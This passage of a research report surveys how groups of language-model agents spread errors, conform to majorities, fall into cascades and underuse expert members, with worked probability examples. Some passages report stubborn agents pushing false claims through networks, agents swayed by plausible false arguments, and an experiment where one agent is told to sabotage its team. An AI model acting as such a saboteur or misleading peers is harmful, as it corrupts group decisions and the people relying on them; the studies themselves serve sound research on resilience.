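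ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

so if 90% survives each round, halving takes about 6.6 rounds. The agents' behavior matched this closely, and they agreed sooner in denser networks.

When Yazici and colleagues used the model to predict whether the agents would agree on a position for, neutral or against, it was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. Groups drifted against bitcoin and in favor of veganism, even when most of the agents had started on the other side. The language model's leanings mattered more than the agents' starting opinions.

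Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, revise their confidence in a statement after hearing another agent's confidence. In 5% to 24% of the exchanges where the two clearly disagreed, the model moved away from the other agent, which no form of averaging can produce. He then connected groups of 12 agents in several patterns. On common misconceptions, such as goldfish having a three-second memory, changing the pattern moved the final confidence by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In larger simulations, for four of the eight models, groups came to believe the false statements through their exchanges.

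Stubborn agents also had less influence there. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents using the measured rules and made up to a tenth of them immovable. This moved the average final opinion by no more than 0.15. The stubborn agents did, however, prevent agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

This result seems to contradict Abedini and colleagues, but the studies varied different things. Dhayalkar changed how densely the agents were connected and did not place the stubborn agents at a hub. His agents were models much weaker than those companies use for serious work, and they heard one percentage at a time, without arguments. Perhaps more important, his statements were about general knowledge, on which a model already has a view that can counteract or reinforce what it hears. The connections probably matter most for claims like the supplier's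 defect rate, where an agent knows only what other agents tell it.

A developer can also use a fixed formula, instead of the language model, to do the averaging. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Akbar, Platnick and colleagues stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One model wrote the agent's messages, another scored the messages it received, and a fixed formula with a setting for stubbornness updated the belief. Groups of 20 agents behaved much as the classical theory predicts. As the share of agents whose beliefs never changed rose from 5% to 40%, the majority moved smoothly toward those agents' position, with no tipping point.

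Translating beliefs from numbers into language and back introduced errors. When every agent was easy to persuade and the average starting belief was 0.50, the groups should have settled near 0.50. Those running on GPT-5.4 did, but groups on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Agents read each message as slightly more negative than its author's belief, and these differences accumulated. A group can thus confidently agree on a belief that none of its members' evidence supports, even with no stubborn agent or false claim at the start.

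### Errors with and without an orchestrator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared patterns of connection on practical work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of group: independent agents whose outputs the software simply joined together, a centralized group with an orchestrator, a decentralized group that debated, and a hybrid of the centralized and decentralized groups.

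Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures are for "trace-level" amplification, which estimates from the tokens in the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper's task-level measure, which divides the group's failure rate by that of a single agent, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent failed half its tasks, a factor of 1.2 would mean that the group failed 60%.

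The figure of 17.2 reflects mistakes that went straight into the final output because nothing compared the independent agents' answers. It doesn't measure how false claims spread from one agent to another, since these agents never read one another's work. Kim and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's lower figure to its checking of results before combining them.

Less amplification did not always mean better work. Compared with a single agent, the groups' scores changed as follows:

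| Task | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | 0% |
| Working in a computer terminal | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

Independent agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis despite their high error amplification, and they beat the centralized group at terminal tasks. Both designs did badly at planning, because each step depended on the one before and dividing the work mostly added messages. How well a task divides can matter more than how well a design contains errors, so amplification alone is a poor guide to performance. The study's statistical model, which also included the number of tools and the strength of a single agent, explained 37% of the variation in performance.

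### A hub can filter errors or broadcast them

An orchestrator sees every worker's output before anyone else does, so it can stop a worker's mistake from reaching the rest. But its position also means that its own mistakes reach everyone.

A star network does not necessarily reduce the average risk compared with a mesh. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, a stubborn agent persuaded 65% of the others when it was at the hub and 24% when it was a worker. If the stubborn agent were equally likely to be any of the six, the average would be 31%, close to the 33% in a mesh. The star would be worse than the mesh if the hub were the source in more than about 22% of cases. That is quite possible in practice, because the orchestrator at the hub usually handles more text than any worker and writes the summaries that the others rely on.

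A star has the advantage of concentrating the risk at its hub, where a developer can add more checks. One setting of Xie and colleagues' checking software, for instance, verifies uncertain claims only when they come from a hub. In a mesh, a developer would have to check every agent or cut some connections, and cutting connections also slows the spread of correct information.

The hub can filter out false claims only if it has something to check claims against, such as the inspection log in the supplier team. Without the log, an orchestrator would probably accept the researcher's 12% and put it in the instructions to the analyst, the writer and the reviewer, who would then have even less reason to question it.

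## Why agents give way to a majority

Contagion and averaging models describe how readily agents adopt one another's claims, but not why an agent with the right answer would give it up. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people do this. Other people's answers are evidence, because someone who disagrees may know something they don't. People also feel pressure to agree, because disagreeing can lead to conflict or rejection. Researchers call it conformity when an agent switches its stated answer to the one others hold because they hold it, without learning any new facts about the question.

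The right remedy depends on why agents give way. Agents that treat a majority as evidence need to know what the majority's answers are based on. A secret ballot can help agents that respond to pressure.

### Information cascades

Following others can be rational and still lead a whole group to the wrong answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the information behind them. A cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy the earlier decisions regardless of their own information.

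Suppose a line of agents must decide whether a supplier meets its limit on defective parts. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each agent inspects a different batch, and each inspection points to the right answer 70% of the time. The agents announce only "yes" or "no".

Agent 1 announces the answer its inspection suggests, so agent 2 can infer the result of that inspection. If agent 2's own inspection agrees, it gives the same answer, and if not, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin. Now suppose both agents have said "yes" but agent 3's inspection suggests "no".

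If the true answer is yes, the chance of hearing two yeses is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

because agent 2 says "yes" either after a matching inspection or after a lucky coin flip. If the true answer is no, the chance is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Agent 3's own result has a probability of 0.3 if the answer is yes and 0.7 if it is no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is yes is therefore

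(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

Agent 3 should say "yes" despite its own inspection. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have said "yes" whatever its inspection showed, so it learns nothing from that answer and faces the same choice, as does every later agent. Even if a hundred agents agree, their agreement is based only on the announcements of the first two.

If the first two agents give different answers, which happens 21% of the time, their results cancel and agent 3 starts afresh. Otherwise, a correct cascade begins with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. The chance that a long line ends up in a wrong cascade is

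0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247

or about 25%, not much better than the 30% error rate of a single agent.

If five agents inspect their batches separately and then vote, the majority is wrong only when at least three inspections are misleading, which happens about 16% of the time. If they announce their answers in turn, the majority is wrong about 25% of the time. Increasing the group to eleven lowers the error rate of a separate vote to about 8%, but adding agents does not lower the error rate when they answer in turn. These figures assume that inspection errors are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model.

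The calculation supports having agents give their first answers privately, before they see anyone else's. Agents can also announce their inspection results along with their verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see what their predecessors knew, contrary evidence keeps accumulating and eventually changes the group's behavior. In the example, just one more inspection that suggested "no", if everyone could see the result, would be enough to make the next agent rely on its own inspection again.

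*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes something like a cascade among agents that assess applications in sequence. It reports that large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors, so the first agent's decision passed down the line unchanged. But similar models would often agree even if they decided separately, so the rate of agreement alone does not establish a cascade.

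### Hiding the vote count

A better test compares agents that can see earlier choices with agents that cannot. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran one with 13 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Each agent looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents could not see how many recommendations a song had. Sixteen populations of 720 agents each saw the running counts, and half of these populations also saw the titles sorted by popularity.

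When agents saw counts, separate populations of the same model produced different hits, whereas two random halves of a population without counts recommended the songs in nearly the same proportions. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts in 12 of the 13 models, and in all 13 when the titles were sorted by popularity.

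Hiding the counts removed most of the influence of early luck. If a system has to show the counts, it may help not to sort by them. Sorting moved the recommendations further from independent choices for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 65% on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, strayed less from independent choices than the others.

The agents also recovered less reliably than people. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how seeing download counts affected real listeners. Later downloads moved back toward the songs' independent ranking in 15 of 16 human groups, while the AI populations showed no consistent recovery. The comparison is loose because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. No song is objectively best, so the experiment measures how far groups depart from independent judgment, not how often they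 are wrong.

### Asch and the pressure to agree

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a target line. The right answer was obvious, but on some trials all the others gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) recounts that participants went along with the group on about 32% of those trials. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one of the others gave the correct answer.

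The effect of that one ally suggests that pressure played a large part. Six people against one is still a lopsided majority, so a participant who was only counting answers would have had little reason to change so much. But the ally also confirmed what the participant could see, so the result doesn't rule out evidence as a cause.

Describing a social setting can also change how AI agents vote. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple. They gave the agent a private preference and told it that the people it had asked preferred the other fruit. Neither choice was correct, so the others' opinions were not evidence of a right answer.

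Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) sided with the others more often when ballots showed their names than when ballots were anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to names but conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would affect its evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to either. Anonymous ballots are therefore an easy way to reduce conformity, but only in some models. The models may also have been acting out how a person would behave in such a meeting. An agent that changes its vote may still represent its original premise internally.

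It is not always clear what the pressure to conform depends on. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or an executive had ordered it. The models seem to have responded more to the norm itself than to the authority behind it.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues adapted Asch's design to questions with a correct answer. They tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, school science, college-level questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, the researchers gave it the question again in a fresh context, along with the answers of seven scripted peers, without reasons.

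When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average, well below the 32% Asch found in people. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest, did so 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, which fits the idea that agents use others' answers as evidence when they are unsure. On the line task, five models exceeded the human rate, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 exceeded it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

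The researchers then gave the peers labels or changed one peer's answer, and repeated the tests with an instruction to reason before answering:

| What the seven peers did | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Six wrong, one right, no labels | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| All wrong, labeled as the model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| All wrong, labeled as GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |
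| All wrong, labeled as AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| All wrong, labeled as humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| All wrong, in the model's own color group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| All wrong, in the other color group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

Having one ally reduced conformity among Asch's participants, but it had mixed effects on these models. The four largest conformed slightly less, while five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models abandoned the wrong answer mainly when the correct peers neared or reached a majority, which looks more like counting votes than fear of standing alone.

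But the number of peers who agree cannot explain the effect of the labels. The color groups were arbitrary, so a peer's color had no bearing on whether its answer was right, yet a wrong majority from the other group was much less persuasive than one from the agent's own group. Ten of the 12 models also conformed more to peers from their own model family, but the average increase was statistically significant only when the researchers left out Llama 3.2 3B.

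Depending on the labels, a correct answer could even increase conformity. When six AI assistants were wrong and one human was right, conformity was 20.0%, higher than when all seven AI assistants were wrong. With reasoning, it was only 6.9%.

Reasoning thus halved conformity and removed most of the effect of the labels, but it may also make models harder to correct. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Soffer et al., 2026), which showed models the answers of six simulated peers, reasoning made the models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

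### Yielding, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent might change its answer simply because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the other agents' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

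Hao and colleagues counted an agent as yielding if it kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only its peers' answers, without their reasoning. If it switched only when it could also read the reasoning, the change looks like persuasion. If an agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone, they did not attribute the change to its peers.

| Type of change | Number | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
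|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second thoughts | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| Yielding | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Persuasion | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases even when alone, so a study that didn't test them alone would have wrongly attributed many changes to the group. Of the agents that kept their answers when alone, 29% gave way to the majority. The method can't show whether they treated the other answers as evidence or responded to them as pressure.

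Yielding sometimes corrected an error. After adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while correct agents switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. But almost half of the wrong agents that had kept their answers when alone had no correct peer to follow.

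Being persuaded by an argument wasn't reliably better than simply yielding, either. In another test, one peer gave GPT-4o a wrong answer on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false argument. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus (December 2025). Asking agents to explain their answers lets other agents check the reasoning, but it can also make a mistaken agent more convincing.

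Here, a majority vote on the agents' private first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Exchanging answers and reasoning raised this to 77.4% but doubled the number of tokens. Letting agents reconsider alone also reached 77.4%, with far fewer tokens than the exchange.

Telling agents to think independently was less useful. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the fifth of agents they judged most likely to adopt a peer's answer. It made the agents less likely to change their answers, but no better at judging when they should. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

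### Escaping a wrong majority

Agents sometimes break away from a shared mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small teams of agents logic puzzles about characters who told the truth, lied or could do either. The agents assigned a role to each character, debated the roles one at a time and then revised their answers.

How often agents that began a round in a wrong majority corrected themselves depended heavily on their model. They ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% on GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team (all 2025 models). Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority have made the mistake themselves, so their rates reflect the difficulty of spotting one's own error as well as conformity.

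Such escapes were rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest positive correlation with a team's final accuracy. Debate also raised the share of six-character puzzles that teams solved completely from 6% to 47%. Hiding agents' confidence scores made no significant difference, though it might be expected to stop the most confident agent from winning.

Agents that first answer alone can still drop their answers once discussion starts. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared 500 human group chats about a card puzzle with discussions among agents running on three sizes of Qwen3 and on gpt-oss-20b, all models from 2025. All participants, human and AI, answered alone first. The agents followed majorities more than people did and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member of a group had initially made a particular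 choice, people almost always brought it up, but agents often did not.

Results improved modestly when a facilitator revealed all the agents' first answers at the start of the discussion. Wrong majorities were only part of the problem, since groups in which all three agents began with the right answer still lost an average of 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Tak and colleagues chose small models because the puzzle is too easy for stronger ones; groups of GPT-5 agents reached 98.3% accuracy.

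Private first answers can protect a group only if the system uses them. If the final decision depends only on what agents say after the discussion, a correct first answer may have no effect. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting and combining the answers before the discussion starts, though they did not test this.

### When a larger group chooses differently

The number of agents can also change what a group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a "naming game" in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025 preprint, published in PNAS in 2026). Two agents at a time each choose one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and score points if they match. Each agent remembers only its recent games and, as Quadir explains in a university announcement, never learns that it belongs to a larger group.

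The models were GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025. For large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then simulated the games from those probabilities instead of running thousands of live agents.

The groups' choices departed from the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Some groups amplified a slight preference until they nearly always agreed on the favored word. Others developed a strong preference even though their members started out neutral. Still others reversed the initial preference. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

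In small groups, a few early matches by chance could decide which word won. In larger groups, chance averaged out, and small biases in how the model responded to its recent games accumulated until the same word won every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The results show that a group can reliably reach a choice that its members did not initially favor. This failure differs from an error of fact because the task had no true answer and the scoring rewarded agents for matching.

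*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a related effect of size in groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence held steady or strengthened, while the model's own leaning tended to weaken. A developer who tests five agents and then deploys fifty may therefore get a different decision from the same model and instructions.

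## How groups of agents use or waste their best-informed member

A group can also fail because it defers too little to its best-informed member. When one agent knows much more than the others, they may treat its answer as one opinion among several and settle on a worse answer than that agent would have given alone.

### How much weight the best agent deserves

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should choose between two options when its members have the same goal but differ in how often they are right. The answer is a weighted vote. If member *i* is right with probability pᵢ, its vote should have the weight

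wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

which is the logarithm of its odds of being right. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its answer is evidence for the other option.

Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time thinks a supplier meets its limit on defective parts, and three agents that are each right 60% of the time disagree. The first agent's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20. The others have weights of about 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so the group should side with the one against the three. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first agent is right:

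(0.9 × 0.4³) / (0.9 × 0.4³ + 0.1 × 0.6³) ≈ 0.73

The weighted vote would be right 90% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple majority with random tie-breaking. Six of the weaker agents could outvote the best one if they all agreed (a combined weight of 2.43 against 2.20), but including six would raise the group's accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.1%.

When all the agents are equally accurate, their votes get equal weight and an ordinary majority vote is best, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows for groups of language models. With only two agents, weighting votes by accuracy amounts to following the more accurate one.

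Real systems rarely meet the rule's conditions. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) assume for simplicity that members make their mistakes independently and that the two options are equally likely at the start. They regard only the independence assumption as a serious restriction. If the three weaker agents were copies that always made the same mistake, they should share one vote. The formula also applies only to questions with two options. On an exam question with ten options, an agent that is right 40% of the time is far better than chance, but the formula would give it a negative weight.

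The group also has to know how accurate each member is. An agent that answers 18 of 20 test questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At 68% its weight would be 0.75, and the three weaker agents should outvote it. The problem is worse with a short perfect record, because the formula gives infinite weight to an agent that got three out of three. Berend and Kontorovich analyze a Bayesian remedy that starts with an assumption about how accurate members are likely to be. If it assumes that every level of accuracy is equally likely, the estimated accuracy of an agent that got three out of three is 80%.

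### Teams that know who the expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give an expert enough weight when they settle a question by discussion. Each agent in a team of four first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. The team's answer was the majority of their final answers.

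Two of the tasks come from research on human teams. The team imagines a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht and ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in an expert ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. A random order would average about 75. In a third task, a hidden profile, the team ranks four candidates for student president. Pappu and colleagues created an expert by giving one agent all the special information, such as the experts' reasons for each item's usefulness.

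| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion by itself did not reduce accuracy. Teams lost accuracy when only one member was an expert, and on the survival tasks, knowing which one made little difference. This was true even though the instructions that named the expert also told agents to start from its complete ranking and avoid averaging. The main difficulty on these tasks was therefore using the expert, not identifying it. Naming the expert helped more on the student election, where it removed a little under half of the gap.

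More forceful instructions worked better. An automatic prompt optimizer produced instructions saying that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy, which reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6, so this closed two-thirds of the gap, but it left the team with little reason to discuss the task. All the agents in these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024.

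### What the 41% loss measures

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Some teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Here the "expert" was whichever model had answered a given question correctly, so it could change with every question.

| Accuracy (%) | Best model alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
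|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's best-known result is that teams lose between 6.3% and 41.1% compared with their best member. These figures come from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the paper's conclusion attributes them to teams that did. The figures also compare each team with an imaginary team that always picks a correct member if it has one, rather than with the best member's score. When the team knew who the expert was, the loss was between 3.7% and 24.2%.

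The last column is a very demanding standard, because four agents guessing at random on a question with four options would include at least one correct answer 68% of the time, and nobody could tell the lucky guess from knowledge. Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 points below their best single model on four of the benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. They always beat the average of their members. A developer who already knows which model is best would still get better results by using it alone, and would pay for one agent instead of four.

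Telling the agents which member was the expert raised accuracy above that of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On three of them, it closed more than half of the gap to the imaginary team, so identifying the expert was at least as big a problem there as making use of it. But Pappu and colleagues needed the answer key to choose the expert, and on SimpleQA the optimized instructions told agents that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct". The results show that agents can defer when told to, but in practice nobody could tell them so reliably which member to defer to.

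### Compromise, team size and sabotage

To find out how teams failed to use their experts' knowledge, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in 30 conversations per ranking task. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. In one conversation from the Moon ranking task, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the team would be on the sunlit side and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

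Teams whose members compromised more often did worse relative to their expert (correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election). Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions (0.58 and 0.61), and better when the others deferred to it. The yacht task showed similar trends, but they were not statistically significant. These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the worse results, since a team might compromise more on a ranking it already finds difficult. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but did not test models without that training.

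Too much stubbornness seems to be rarer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counted 456 transcripts in which agents communicated badly. Agents accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence in 156 of them, and clung to incompatible positions despite counterarguments in only five.

Larger teams fell further behind their experts. Across teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and this gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 on the three ranking tasks, even when the team knew who the expert was. Simple averaging would produce this pattern, because an expert's share of the result falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight.

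Averaging limits a saboteur's influence in the same way. In a separate experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's performance. The teams' results on both survival tasks hardly changed, but the experiment had only three runs per condition. None of these teams had an expert, so the experiment did not test whether a team can listen to an expert while resisting a saboteur. The protection may also depend on the task. An agent can move a ranking slightly toward a bad suggestion, but an agent choosing between fixed answers must either switch or keep its answer. In Abedini and colleagues' mesh networks, a single stubborn agent persuaded a third of the agents that had been right.

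### How people use their experts

Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike their agents, reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. They cite a 2002 study by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal and two studies from the early 1980s by Yetton and Bottger.

The Moon task allows a fairly direct comparison with human groups. Bottger and Yetton, in *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, gave it to 80 groups of managers and business students. Bottger used it in four studies with 400 people in a doctoral thesis, *Group composition and performance*. Bottger found that people thought the members who talked most had the most influence, but actual influence depended mainly on expertise. Groups used their knowledge well only when they let members participate in proportion to what they knew.

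Pappu and colleagues' agents each had to speak once per round, even when they had nothing to add. Proposing a compromise is an easy way to contribute, so this rule might explain part of the difference between people and agents. However, letting agents skip their turn in a version of the benchmark test did not consistently help. When the expert was named, groups that allowed skipping scored 2 points higher than groups in ordinary discussion on MMLU-Pro and 2 to 5 points lower on the other four benchmarks.

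The source of the expertise also differs. Bottger's experts were people who were good at the task, while the expert agent had NASA's reasons in its context. That should have made its case easier to argue, so the agents still compare poorly with the human groups. But the human results cover one kind of problem, and people do not always recognize expertise. According to *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000), they can do so only when the task has certain features. One is demonstrability, which means that someone with the right answer can show that it is right. This is much easier in algebra than with a list of survival gear.

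Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups of people discuss information more thoroughly and weight it more appropriately when every member knows who is expert at what.

### Specialists and job titles

Developers often try to create expertise by giving an agent a role, such as "clinical physician". In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the role from that of specialized training. In their simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents judged 20 statements about what drugs treat, half of them false. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw its neighbors' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, then answered again. The agents ran on a general version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or on 14 specialists, similar models with further training in fields such as medicine,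 chemistry and mathematics.

| Agents | Share holding the most common answer at the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists with the same role | 100% | 99% |
| Generalists with random roles | 93% | 97% |
| Mostly specialists, random roles | 70% | 88% |
| Mostly specialists, matching roles | 72% | 86% |

Copies of the generalist changed their minds more when they were given different roles, but mostly back and forth. Specialists started with real disagreements and moved much further toward one another, partly because they had further to move. Some specialists consistently had more influence than others, though differences between agents explained less than 6% of the variation in influence. Giving each specialist a title that matched its training had no detectable effect on agreement, and specialists differed less in influence with accurate titles than with random ones.

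This experiment measured agreement, and agents can agree on something false. It was also unclear which agent deserved to lead. Before any discussion, the medical model, which had the title "clinical physician," was right about 70% of the statements, the same share as the generalist. A model trained for conversation in many languages was right about 85%. These scores show why a group should test an agent before trusting its title, but they are a poor guide to the models' medical knowledge in general. There were only 20 statements, and Savcisens and colleagues chose them partly because the medical model and the others disagreed on them.

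Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The generalists with random roles were 83% confident on average but right only 64% of the time. The log-odds formula would give an agent with those figures a weight of 1.59 based on its confidence but 0.58 based on its accuracy, so a group that weighted it by confidence would give it almost three times the influence its accuracy justified. These percentages come from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Confident wording is even easier to produce, because an agent can write "certainly" without knowing anything more.

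### When an agent should defer

Pappu and colleagues draw on the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who argue that people should replace their own judgment with a recognized authority's instead of averaging the two. The log-odds rule sometimes has the same result, as in the example with one strong agent and three weak ones, where the weak agents' votes never change the outcome. Under the same rule, though, the group should stop deferring if six weak agents independently agree against the strong one. Votes also leave out reasons, so an agent that is usually less accurate should still speak up if it notices that the expert has misread a number.

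A sensible default is therefore to accept the better-placed agent's answer unless someone can point to a specific error in it. What makes an agent better placed depends on the question:

| Reason to defer | Example from the supplier team | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated accuracy on this kind of question | An agent that read 95 of 100 test logs correctly reports the defect rate | Its reading of the contract, which nobody has tested |
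| Direct access to the evidence | Only the researcher has the inspection log | A figure that conflicts with the lines it quotes from the log |
| Authority to decide | A manager agent may renew the contract despite the defects | The defect rate, which a decision cannot change |

An agent's authority gives others a reason to carry out its decisions, but not to believe its claims. If the manager renews the contract, the other agents can prepare the paperwork and still record a defect rate of 21%. A group that confuses following a decision with believing a claim may change its records to fit its instructions.

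Experiments have tested these reasons to very different degrees. The survival tasks tested access, since one agent had information that the others lacked. The teams used that information badly. Anthropic's experiment with unreliable scouts tested whether an agent could judge sources by their record, and newer models generally did better. The evidence on authority comes from people. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), groups did worse when members learned how well everyone had performed and the worst performer was then given the power to decide. Without that feedback, giving the worst performer power did not have the same effect.

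### A registry of measured competence

A group could record how often each agent has been right, on what kind of question and in how many tests. This record would be a form of transactive memory, and agents could use it to look up whom to trust instead of guessing from titles. Each entry would need to cover the model together with its tools and sources, because the same model without the inspection log would have very different accuracy on defect rates. A developer would also have to repeat the tests after changing the model.

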